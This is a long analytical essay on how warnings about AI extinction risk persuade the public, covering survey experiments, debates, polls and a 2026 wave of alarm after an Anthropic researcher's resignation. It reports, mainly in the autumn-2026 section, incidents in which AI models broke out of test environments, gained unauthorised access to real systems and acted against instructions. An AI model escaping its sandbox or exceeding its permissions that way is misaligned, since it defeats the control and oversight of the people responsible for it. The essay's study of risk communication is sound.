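| Edition | On how likely it is | On present systems |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Implausible to some, likely to others; some see a "low-likelihood" risk | Too limited to pose a significant risk |
| First full report, January 2025 | The same split, but now a "modest-likelihood" risk | Modest progress towards the abilities that would be needed |
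| Second full report, February 2026 | Experts still disagree | Not yet capable of it, but improving at working autonomously and better at recognising tests |

The words "low" and "modest" describe only the group in the middle, and nobody attached a number to either, so the change from one to the other may not reflect a rise in the experts' estimate. The panel had also grown by about 20 people in the meantime. Perhaps some members became more worried, or perhaps an editor thought that "low" sounded dismissive of a view that many contributors held.

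The last column is better evidence, because it concerns things researchers can observe. Over 21 months, the systems it describes went from being too limited to matter to getting better at some of the things a takeover would require. The disagreement about the odds hardly changed, which suggests that the experts weren't mainly disagreeing about what current models can do. Someone who thinks engineers will fix each problem as it appears can accept all these findings and stay calm.

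Political support for the report didn't grow with the evidence. Shortly after the first full edition came out, the US vice president, JD Vance, told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. A year later the United States declined to back the second edition, although the report contained no recommendations or probabilities.

### Signatures and commitments

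Critics of broadly worded statements say that organisers attract signatures by leaving out any commitment. The lists of signatories support this criticism. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which required nothing of them, but none of the three signed the pause letter or the superintelligence statement. Their companies continued to train more powerful models after May 2023 without breaking any commitment made in the statement.

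However, the organisers of the 2023 sentence may not have given anything up. Two months earlier, the pause letter had called for a definite commitment and got none. If Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were never going to promise to stop, the organisers could get their signatures only on a vague text.

A specific demand can also do damage. Zvi didn't sign the pause letter but was at first glad that it existed, and he now thinks he was wrong. In his view, it weakened the effect of the extinction statement, and opponents used it for years to mock anyone who worried about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted to stop everything in March 2023, when most of them hadn't.

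Defenders of the sentence mainly reply that it made the subject respectable. One commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that people who had kept quiet for years, for fear of sounding crazy, could now point to the list, but soon added that signers might still find ways to back out. Another puts the full text and some of the signers' names on a slide in almost every talk to officials and business leaders. Politicians used it in much the same way. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament in September 2023, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it the following month in the speech announcing a national AI safety institute.

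Sunak's government did more than quote the statement. It spent money, and the summit it organised led to Bengio's report. The statement can't have caused all of this, because Britain had already announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, a month before anyone signed. The signatures probably made it easier to defend in public what a few officials already wanted to do. That was useful, but much less than Hinton or Bengio was asking for by 2026.

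The organisers might have learned more from the same signers. One commenter suggested sending each signer a table of the risks that CAIS had described and asking for a probability for each. The table could also have had a column for the measures the signer would accept at that probability. Some would have refused to fill it in, but the 22-word statement would have stayed the same, and readers would have known whether the head of an AI company had signed with 1 per cent or 30 per cent in mind.

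## Tests of which warnings persuade

A list of signatures shows only who endorses a warning. Researchers can test whether the warning changes people's minds by questioning the same people before and after they hear it, or by giving different warnings to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. Random groups give better evidence, because people who are asked the same question twice may change their answer to please the organisers, or because spending an hour thinking about any danger makes it seem bigger.

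No known experiment has shown people the same AI warning from the same speaker and changed only the stated certainty. So it is unknown whether Hinton would persuade more people if he sounded as sure as Yudkowsky. Existing studies compare different speakers, articles or subjects. The best evidence about hedging itself comes from experiments on unemployment figures and COVID-19 statistics.

### The Munk Debate

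On 22 June 2023 Bengio and Tegmark defended the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67 per cent before the debate to 64 per cent afterwards, and the share that disagreed rose from 33 to 36 per cent. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the side that gains votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

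The second vote isn't very reliable. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that the voting system broke down at the end, so people had to vote later by email, and nobody outside the organisation knows how many did. The first result to circulate was 61 to 39. If 500 randomly chosen people had replied, chance alone could have moved the result by about 4 points either way.

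The side that starts with a majority also has more votes to lose. If one person in ten on each side had switched for no particular reason, Bengio's side would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, finishing at 63.6 per cent, almost exactly the actual result. The vote therefore doesn't show that LeCun and Mitchell had the more persuasive case. The result is still disappointing for Bengio, since 92 per cent of the audience had said beforehand that they were willing to change their minds.

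It is also unclear what people were voting on. In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes (2023) points out that the motion had no time limit, yet all four speakers kept arguing about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and what governments should do about it. LeCun accepted that AI could go wrong but expected engineers to prevent it. Byrnes compares this to asking whether fire threatens a city. A resident may say no, because the fire brigade always comes, while the head of the fire brigade has to say yes. An audience member could have switched from yes to no after hearing LeCun and still have wanted strict safety rules.

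Even von Wendt, a sympathetic listener, misunderstood one of Bengio's hedged figures. Von Wendt's summary at first gave 10 to 50 per cent as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote in the comments that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

Von Wendt offered an explanation for the result that he called highly speculative: Mitchell dismissed the whole danger as science fiction, which may have made LeCun look moderate. He thought Bengio might have done better with Yudkowsky beside him than with Tegmark, who agreed with Bengio about nearly everything. If so, hedged warnings would be more persuasive when people also hear near-certain ones. One debate isn't enough to test this, but an experimenter could give some people Bengio's case alone and others Yudkowsky's case followed by Bengio's.

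The presence of opponents probably mattered too. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, about 570 people took a survey that presented arguments for AI risk. When the arguments came with counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. Without counterarguments, estimates rose by an average of 1.3 per cent.

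### An audience for Nate Soares

In March 2026 Soares presented the MIRI book's argument at Harvard, with no opponent on stage. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

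The 89 participants chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, assuming that companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most participants (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

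People who knew less about the subject moved further.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with the experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have paid more attention to the counterarguments, for example that language models learn from human writing and so might understand human values better than earlier designs would. But only two experts lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance. The experts may also have changed their estimates less because they had already heard the arguments.

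The share of the audience who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17 to 28 per cent, and confidence rose most among those with little prior familiarity. Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that people had gained clarity. But a confident speaker could equally have made listeners more confident, whether or not they understood the argument.

Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, a net gain of two people in a group of 89. Strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 per cent, or by 11 people. The question used the wording of the 2023 extinction statement. About 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with that statement in a 2024 survey, so this audience was unusually receptive.

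The survey had no control group, such as a similar audience asked the same questions before and after a talk by Bengio or a talk on another subject, so it can't show how much of the change was due to Soares's bluntness. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and some may have left because they weren't impressed. If none of the 40 changed their minds, the share who raised their estimates drops from 33 per cent to about 22. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to report more worry after the talk, even though the survey was anonymous. They didn't survey the audience again weeks later.

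### Yudkowsky's article and a report on Hinton

The closest thing to a direct comparison between Hinton and MIRI is an April 2023 survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tracks public awareness of the danger. It questioned 350 Americans before and after showing each of them one of seven articles or videos, with 50 people per item. One item was Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for a worldwide shutdown. Another was a Fox News article whose headline called Hinton the AI "godfather" and quoted his remark to CBS that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable".

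| Item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction | Rise in concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in TIME | 11 points | 1.3 |
| Another TIME article, *Why Uncontrollable AI Looks More Likely Than Ever* | about 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News on Hinton's remark | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| The Economist, *How to stop AI going rogue* | about 8 points | 1.5 |

The near-certain warning did much better than the hedged one, but trust in the outlets and article length may explain some of the difference. More than 80 per cent of the people who saw the TIME articles had some trust in the magazine, while only 55 per cent of those who read the Fox article trusted Fox. Across all the items, more trusted outlets and longer articles generally had larger effects.

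The other TIME article is a better comparison because it appeared in the same outlet. Yudkowsky's readers raised their estimates by about 7 points more than the other article's readers did, but both groups became more concerned by the same amount. Perhaps a writer's confidence raises readers' estimates without adding to their concern. The two articles also differ in their arguments and authors, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of certainty.

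Groups of 50 are also small. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 100, two equally persuasive articles would produce a gap of 7 points or more about 8 per cent of the time.

Bengio's name appears in an even smaller test. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, one of four short texts. One text appealed to expert authority, listing Bengio among the signers of the pause letter and citing the 5 per cent figure from the AI Impacts survey. Another told a story in which AI systems gradually take over companies and governments.

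Readers of the expert text reported an average change in concern of 1.52, and readers of the story 1.88, on a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned). The differences among the four texts weren't statistically significant. The expert text took less than half as long to read, which might matter to campaigners writing short advertisements. But Wilson asked people directly whether the text had made them more concerned, which encourages them to say yes, and had no control group reading an unrelated text.

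The results of both tests may be out of date. The Existential Risk Observatory also asks Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts how many mention AI unprompted. About 7 per cent did so in December 2022 and 12 per cent in April 2023. After the rogue-AI incidents of summer 2026, 34 per cent did, according to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. People who have already thought of AI as a cause of extinction will probably learn less from an article like Yudkowsky's, as the members of Soares's audience who were more familiar with the subject seem to have done.

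### Jobs and children before extinction

Persuading people that catastrophe is more likely doesn't necessarily make them act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

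Each person saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. They did this 15 times, so each message came up about three times per person. With this method people have to choose between messages, whereas in an ordinary survey they might rate everything as important.

In tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, warnings about jobs ranked first, closely followed by warnings about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Its best result was fourth of six themes, among people aged 18 to 24. The theme of a warning mattered more than the style in which it was presented.

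This is bad news for Hinton, Bengio and MIRI alike, since the problem seems to be the subject rather than how sure the speaker sounds. But forced choices only rank the messages. If a message about jobs got 35 out of every 100 people to sign a petition and a message about extinction got 30, jobs would rank first, though both messages would be well worth sending. The ranking would be the same if extinction got only one signature. The survey also measured only what people said they would do, and it was run in October 2025, before the incidents that made rogue AI front-page news.

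Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The first explanation draws on terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of their own death cling harder to what they already believe. They think a sentence like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" will catch people's attention and then set off this defence. They admit that they infer this from other topics and have no direct evidence from AI.

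Hardly anyone in the Harvard audience dismissed the message, which is a small counterexample to the theory. But those people had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title, and the theory is mostly about people who would stay away.

An April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll of Americans also suggests that ordinary harms matter more to people than extinction. Respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good worried most about it in daily life. Those who believed it might cause extinction within 50 years also tended to worry, but the link was weaker. The researchers expected positions much more extreme than the public's to have little mass appeal, though they said communication might change public opinion.

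Trippenbach and colleagues propose that campaigners start with harms people already recognise, such as chatbots that encourage suicide, and ask for rules that would also help against larger dangers, such as mandatory safety tests before release and independent audits. They don't conclude that campaigners should drop the subject of extinction, and they see a risk that governments would respond to the಼familiar harms only with something like parental controls. Hinton already asks for independent testing, so he could follow their advice without changing his policy. MIRI would find that harder, because a chatbot that harms teenagers doesn't easily justify a worldwide halt.

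### Fear and a way out

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly about health, and their results are more encouraging than terror management theory implies. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled more than a hundred papers in 2015 and found that appeals to fear generally change attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The appeals worked better when the message included a statement that people could do something about the danger.

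Dire messages about climate change can backfire with some people. In a small experiment published in 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer gave people an article on global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. Those who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical about global warming after the dire ending, apparently because it contradicted this belief.

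Both findings plausibly apply to AI, since they concern how people handle fear rather than what they fear. They suggest that a warning works better when it comes with a remedy. Hinton, Bengio and MIRI all offer one, but readers can't negotiate a treaty or redesign an AI system themselves the way a smoker can quit. They can follow advice to call their representative, though they may doubt that it will help. Offering a remedy therefore probably helps messages about AI less than it helps messages about health.

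### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

At the Munk Debate, Mitchell said that talk of extinction distracts people from problems AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

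The headlines about existential risks made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they increased people's belief that AI could cause such harms, by 0.18 points.

One result did favour Mitchell. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, enough that three or four would pass the usual statistical test by luck even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly failed the test. It also did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where the rating rose by a negligible 0.11.

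Whichever headlines they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing the present harms than the catastrophic ones, and more likely to cause them within ten years. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about the same. This fits the message test, in which warnings about nearby dangers were most persuasive.

So Bengio can warn about extinction without making the public care less about biased algorithms, at least right after they have read the news. Hoes and Gilardi studied readers, not legislators, so Mitchell's worry may still be justified in politics. A parliament has a limited number of days for hearings, and spending them on superintelligence leaves fewer for misinformation.

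### A range costs less trust than "nobody knows"

People who advise against hedging usually assume that listeners won't trust an expert who admits uncertainty. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, one group read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people, another read the same figure with a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other versions dealt with the number of tigers in India and the rise in global temperature.

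The table shows the combined effects from all four experiments, compared with giving the figure alone. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary.

| What people read besides the figure | Change in trust in the figure | Change in trust in the people behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A statement that it is uncertain, without numbers | −0.55 | −0.21 |

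Suppose we pick at random one person who read only the figure and one who read the vague statement. An effect of 0.55 means there is about a 65 per cent chance that the first trusts what they read more than the second does, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. For the range, the chance is about 54 per cent. The effect of −0.03 is too small to distinguish from zero.

BBC News let the researchers repeat the test on its live website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers. Some read that unemployment had risen to 3.9 per cent, and others that it had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem less certain, but it didn't reduce trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

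Hinton and Bengio are making forecasts, which listeners might judge differently from measurements. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested this during the pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They told 2,309 people in Britain either how many people had died of COVID-19 per day in the past week or scientists' forecast for the coming week. Giving a range made no significant difference to trust for either number. A vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust in both numbers, but not in the people who had produced them. In a larger experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries, about the share of older patients who need hospital care, the vague statement again reduced trust more than the range did.

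Studies disagree on how admitting uncertainty affects trust. Kerr and colleagues cite one in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered people's general trust in scientists, and others, on earthquakes and climate, in which admitting uncertainty raised trust. In their own experiments, admitting uncertainty never raised trust.

Studies of advisers have found a similar pattern. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported in 2018 that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but didn't mind advisers who gave a range or a probability. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, mock jurors found a confident witness more believable until they learned that the witness had made a mistake. They then put more trust in a witness who had made the same mistake but had been unsure about it.

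### How far this applies to Hinton and Bengio

Both men hedge in numbers and in words. Hinton's "10 to 20 per cent" is a range, while his "nobody really knows" and Bengio's "great uncertainty" are closer to the vague statement in the experiments. Ranges and vague statements probably differ in their effects for AI too, because they did so for tigers, unemployment, immigration and a pandemic, and for forecasts as well as measurements. If so, Hinton loses little trust by giving a range and somewhat more by just saying that nobody knows. People would mostly lose trust in the claim rather than in Hinton himself.

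However, Hinton normally gives a range without a best estimate. In one of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, a range on its own reduced trust in the figure by about a third of a standard deviation, but a range printed next to a best estimate didn't. Hinton might sound more trustworthy if he said "about 15 per cent, and probably between 10 and 20", though he would then be claiming a best estimate that he may not have.

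He has no good reason to give a narrower range than he believes is right, because people trusted an unemployment figure about as much when the researchers doubled the width of its range. People who welcomed immigration and people who opposed it also reacted in much the same way to uncertainty about migration figures. This suggests that any loss of trust from an honest range wouldn't be limited to people who already doubt the danger.

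The comparison has other weaknesses. Statisticians get their ranges from surveys and a known method, and readers may sense this, whereas Hinton has called his own figure a wild guess. The experiments also didn't test what happens when someone disputes the warning. Readers of the BBC article didn't hear a rival statistician say that the range proved the experts knew nothing, but Jensen Huang dismissed Hinton's estimate in a similar way. Finally, all these experiments measured trust, and a person can trust Hinton completely, accept that the risk is 10 to 20 per cent, and still do nothing. MIRI prefers blunt language mainly because it wants drastic action, and results on trust can't show whether blunt language produces it.

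An experiment could test which warnings persuade people. Researchers could make three versions of an interview with an invented scientist, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent in the first, says that nobody knows in the second, and calls catastrophe nearly certain in the third. Everything else would stay the same, including a critic's reply. A month later, researchers could ask participants how large they think the risk is and whether they would support a halt to AI development that raised prices or delayed new medicines.

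A test of which warnings persuade would have to be fairly large. Each group would need about 700 people to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, which is the size of the effect that giving a range has on trust in a figure. With 50 people per group, as in the comparison of Yudkowsky's article with the report on Hinton, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.56 standard deviations or more.

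## The public alarm of autumn 2026

The experiments showed warnings to a few hundred or a few thousand people at a time, but in September 2026 a probability much like Hinton's reached millions. On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent.

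### What the two men wrote

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate in the face of competitive pressure, though he didn't accuse either of faking it. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held equity in OpenAI.

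Hubinger added that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He called the risk from existing models "low", GDN Online reported, but said he was worried about systems that might soon improve themselves. The Next Web omitted that caveat. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, two other Anthropic safety researchers, backed Coxon's account. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The same blog post gives Hubinger's period as "this decade", which ends in about four years rather than ten.

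Neither post is a clear example of a hedged warning. Coxon gave no probability. He wrote, in an angry accusation, that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and "could" is the only hedge in that claim. Hubinger's figure is a minimum with no upper limit, so Yudkowsky could accept it without changing his mind.

By 13 September Coxon's thread had 169 million views. Jan Leike's similar post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on resigning from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. A summary of the Associated Press story in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described the posts as seen by 100 million people, but X counts views, which can include several by the same person and don't show whether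 anyone was persuaded.

### A statement of uncertainty, heard as a safety alarm

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributes the reaction to AI labs and the public interpreting risk estimates differently. Inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The article asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe.

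Boeing's 10 per cent would come from test flights and failure rates, and another month of testing would hardly change it. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal judgement, and he could reasonably put it at 3 or 40 per cent a year later. But when someone has to decide today, a 10 per cent chance of disaster has the same weight in an expected-value calculation however the speaker arrived at it, so people who found the number alarming hadn't misunderstood it.

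The larger difference is what happens after such a statement. An aircraft maker has to show that a plane is safe before it carries passengers, so a safety chief who talked like this would in effect be announcing that the plane won't fly. Anthropic kept building after Hubinger's statement. Much of the public was applying the strong form of precaution, familiar from aviation, to an industry that has no such rule.

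The comparison fits Hubinger's caveat well because it concerns the next generation of aircraft, not the current one. It fits the remedy less well, because Boeing could remove the danger by cancelling its plane, whereas if Anthropic stopped, its competitors could continue the work.

Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated the figure as a threat. Some took it for fear marketing, coming a few weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Coxon lost his shares, which is evidence against that suspicion in his case, though not in Hubinger's. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Going by the research on fear appeals, this is a real weakness of the posts.

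### Bengio argues from incidents

Bengio had begun to change his argument before any of this. In October 2025, he and Charlotte Stix wrote in TIME about the AI systems that companies develop and use internally, often in private. The article's title, *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025), nearly summarizes his case for precaution. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, published in TIME on 9 September 2026, Bengio (2026) wrote that recent incidents had given readers "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. The article appeared only hours after Coxon's posts, so he had almost certainly written it without knowing of them.

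In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. PBS reported that both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring.

In the AFP interview published on 16 September, Bengio started from the same events and the companies' own alarm. The headline attributes the words "We're losing control" to him, but in the full sentence, as The Korea Times printed it, he was describing what the companies say. He was careful about the worst outcome, calling the destruction of humanity "one extreme" and adding that even the shutdown of a banking system would be very serious. He had answered the comparison with Pascal's wager in much the same way.

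Bengio opened his speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, which he published as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, with AI agents that had acted "against instructions". He told the diplomats that many independent experts had validated the evidence. He gave no probability, but he acknowledged uncertainty in half a sentence, "Although the future remains uncertain and debated", and again near the end with the image of a car speeding into dense fog.

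He also called the dangers "real and imminent", which is hard to reconcile with a future that is uncertain and debated. "Imminent" is fair if he meant more incidents like the summer's, but if he meant extinction, he was claiming to know the timing, which he has always said nobody knows.

Escapes like these can support part of Bengio's case. A listener might think there is a 20 per cent chance that companies can't control their most capable agents, and that such escapes are three times as likely if they can't as if they can. The escapes would then raise the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43 per cent. If the same listener thinks uncontrollable agents would lead to extinction in one case out of twenty, the estimate of extinction rises from 1 per cent to about 2. But the escapes give no direct evidence about whether uncontrollable agents would cause extinction, and on that question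 Bengio still has to argue from ignorance and from the size of the loss.

Bengio's demands had become stricter. He told the Council that developers must show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". This is the strong form of the precautionary principle, which he had reserved in his 2024 essay for a world that could coordinate perfectly. It also goes further than the approval before release that Hinton favours, because a company would need permission before training the system. Bengio also wanted compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would then have to price a risk that nobody can estimate, and if they all refused, the requirement would amount to a ban.

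In the CBS News interview of 24 November, he said "We're racing towards huge dangers", again without saying how likely they were. But he told the Security Council he was confident that people can create AI that stays under their control. This was in line with the optimism he had expressed in January, and he had not returned to his earlier despair.

### Hinton still argues from uncertainty

Hinton's argument changed less in these months. On *Newsnight* he was asked about a researcher's estimate, evidently Hubinger's, and he treated it much as he treats his own, as reasonable but not something anyone knows how to calculate.

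Hinton also seems to have been less impressed by the summer's events than Bengio was. In November he said that governments might need a serious incident before they acted, which suggests he didn't think they had already had one.

### The political response

Politicians reacted to Coxon's posts within two days, and over the following weeks several governments took up the subject.

| Date in 2026 | Response |
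|---|---|
| By 10 September | Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, calls the risk "scary as hell" |
| By 10 September | A former British Treasury minister asks for a multinational treaty on superintelligence |
| Mid-September | Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, convenes a briefing for senators |
| 14 September | President Trump dismisses warnings about AI as "hoaxes" |
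| 16 September | Ursula von der Leyen says she will invite the largest AI labs to talks on pacing development |
| 23 September | Bengio addresses the UN Security Council |
| 30 November | Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, calls for a worldwide agreement that humans must always keep control of AI |

Some of this was already under way. Lichtenberg wrote that Sanders "has been working" on legislation to pause AI development, which suggests that Coxon gave him an audience rather than the idea. The measures also differ considerably in strength. A ban on superintelligence would please MIRI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported on 16 September that Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, a position closer to Hinton's.

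Burnham's call came twelve weeks after Coxon resigned. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office set out a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a compact on human oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks. A government can endorse permanent human control without estimating the probability that people will lose it, much as the signers of the 2023 statement could agree on a priority without one.

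### Polls before and after

Pollsters had asked Americans about extinction well before September. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) found that 46 per cent of 20,810 adults chose one of the two highest levels of concern that AI would end the human race. In October 2025, 53 per cent of the 1,770 adults it polled for Yahoo News thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Two more polls followed Coxon's posts: a Politico survey noted in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026), and one in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

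| Poll | What people agreed to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico, reported 16 September 2026 | Fear that AI could end humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

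Every row has a different question, so the steady climb in the right-hand column may not reflect a change in opinion. A person can be concerned about something they consider quite unlikely, and "could threaten" is easier to accept than "will end". In another survey from before September, YouGov asked about any technology ending the human race, and 41 per cent were concerned. Any technology includes AI, so the share should have been at least the 46 per cent of 2023 if opinion had stayed the same and wording didn't matter.

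Poll questions that are repeated are more useful. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53 per cent expected more harm, little changed from March, so the summer's incidents and Coxon's posts together barely affected that answer.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026 among liberals, but went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. Both groups had heard three years of warnings, some hedged and some near-certain, so perhaps the issue had become partisan. In the survey of 18 to 21 September reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Because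 the 2023 and 2026 figures for liberals are three years apart, they don't show how much of the rise happened in September.

On policy, Americans were closer to Hinton and Bengio than to MIRI. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down, while 30 per cent favoured stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reported that most people wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. Support for more regulation predated the alarm. Between February and March, 65 per cent had told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that government had done too little to regulate AI.

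### The case for the insiders' figure

On one reading, September showed that a modest estimate of the risk of catastrophe from people inside the industry can prompt a political response that years of warnings of near-certain catastrophe had not. Lichtenberg found no earlier safety resignation or mass statement from the labs that drew such an immediate response from both sides of politics.

The new element was that people still working at Anthropic, up to its chief executive, agreed with the man who had left. Hinton had been giving almost the same number for two years, most of that time as a Nobel laureate, and Leike and Sharma were insiders too, so neither the number nor its coming from insiders can fully explain the alarm. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but people who don't trust a company may still believe it when it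 admits to a fault.

This reading also lacks a fair comparison. Nobody in Coxon's position has resigned and said that extinction is nearly certain, so we don't know how widely such a post would have spread. Not all later warnings were modest, either. On 3 October the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that everyone dies at about 50 per cent. The title of Irving (2026), *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, restates Bengio's argument about waiting for evidence, though Irving's figure is much higher.

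### The case for incidents, jobs and the elections

The rival explanation is that the public was ready to be alarmed and would have responded to almost any credible warning. In The Star's *When AI goes rogue*, published on 5 August 2026, a month before Coxon resigned, a journalist explained that writing about extinction had seemed premature or like scaremongering until the incidents. The journalist was now thinking again about Soares's near-certain warning, which had stayed in their mind until events made it look relevant. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

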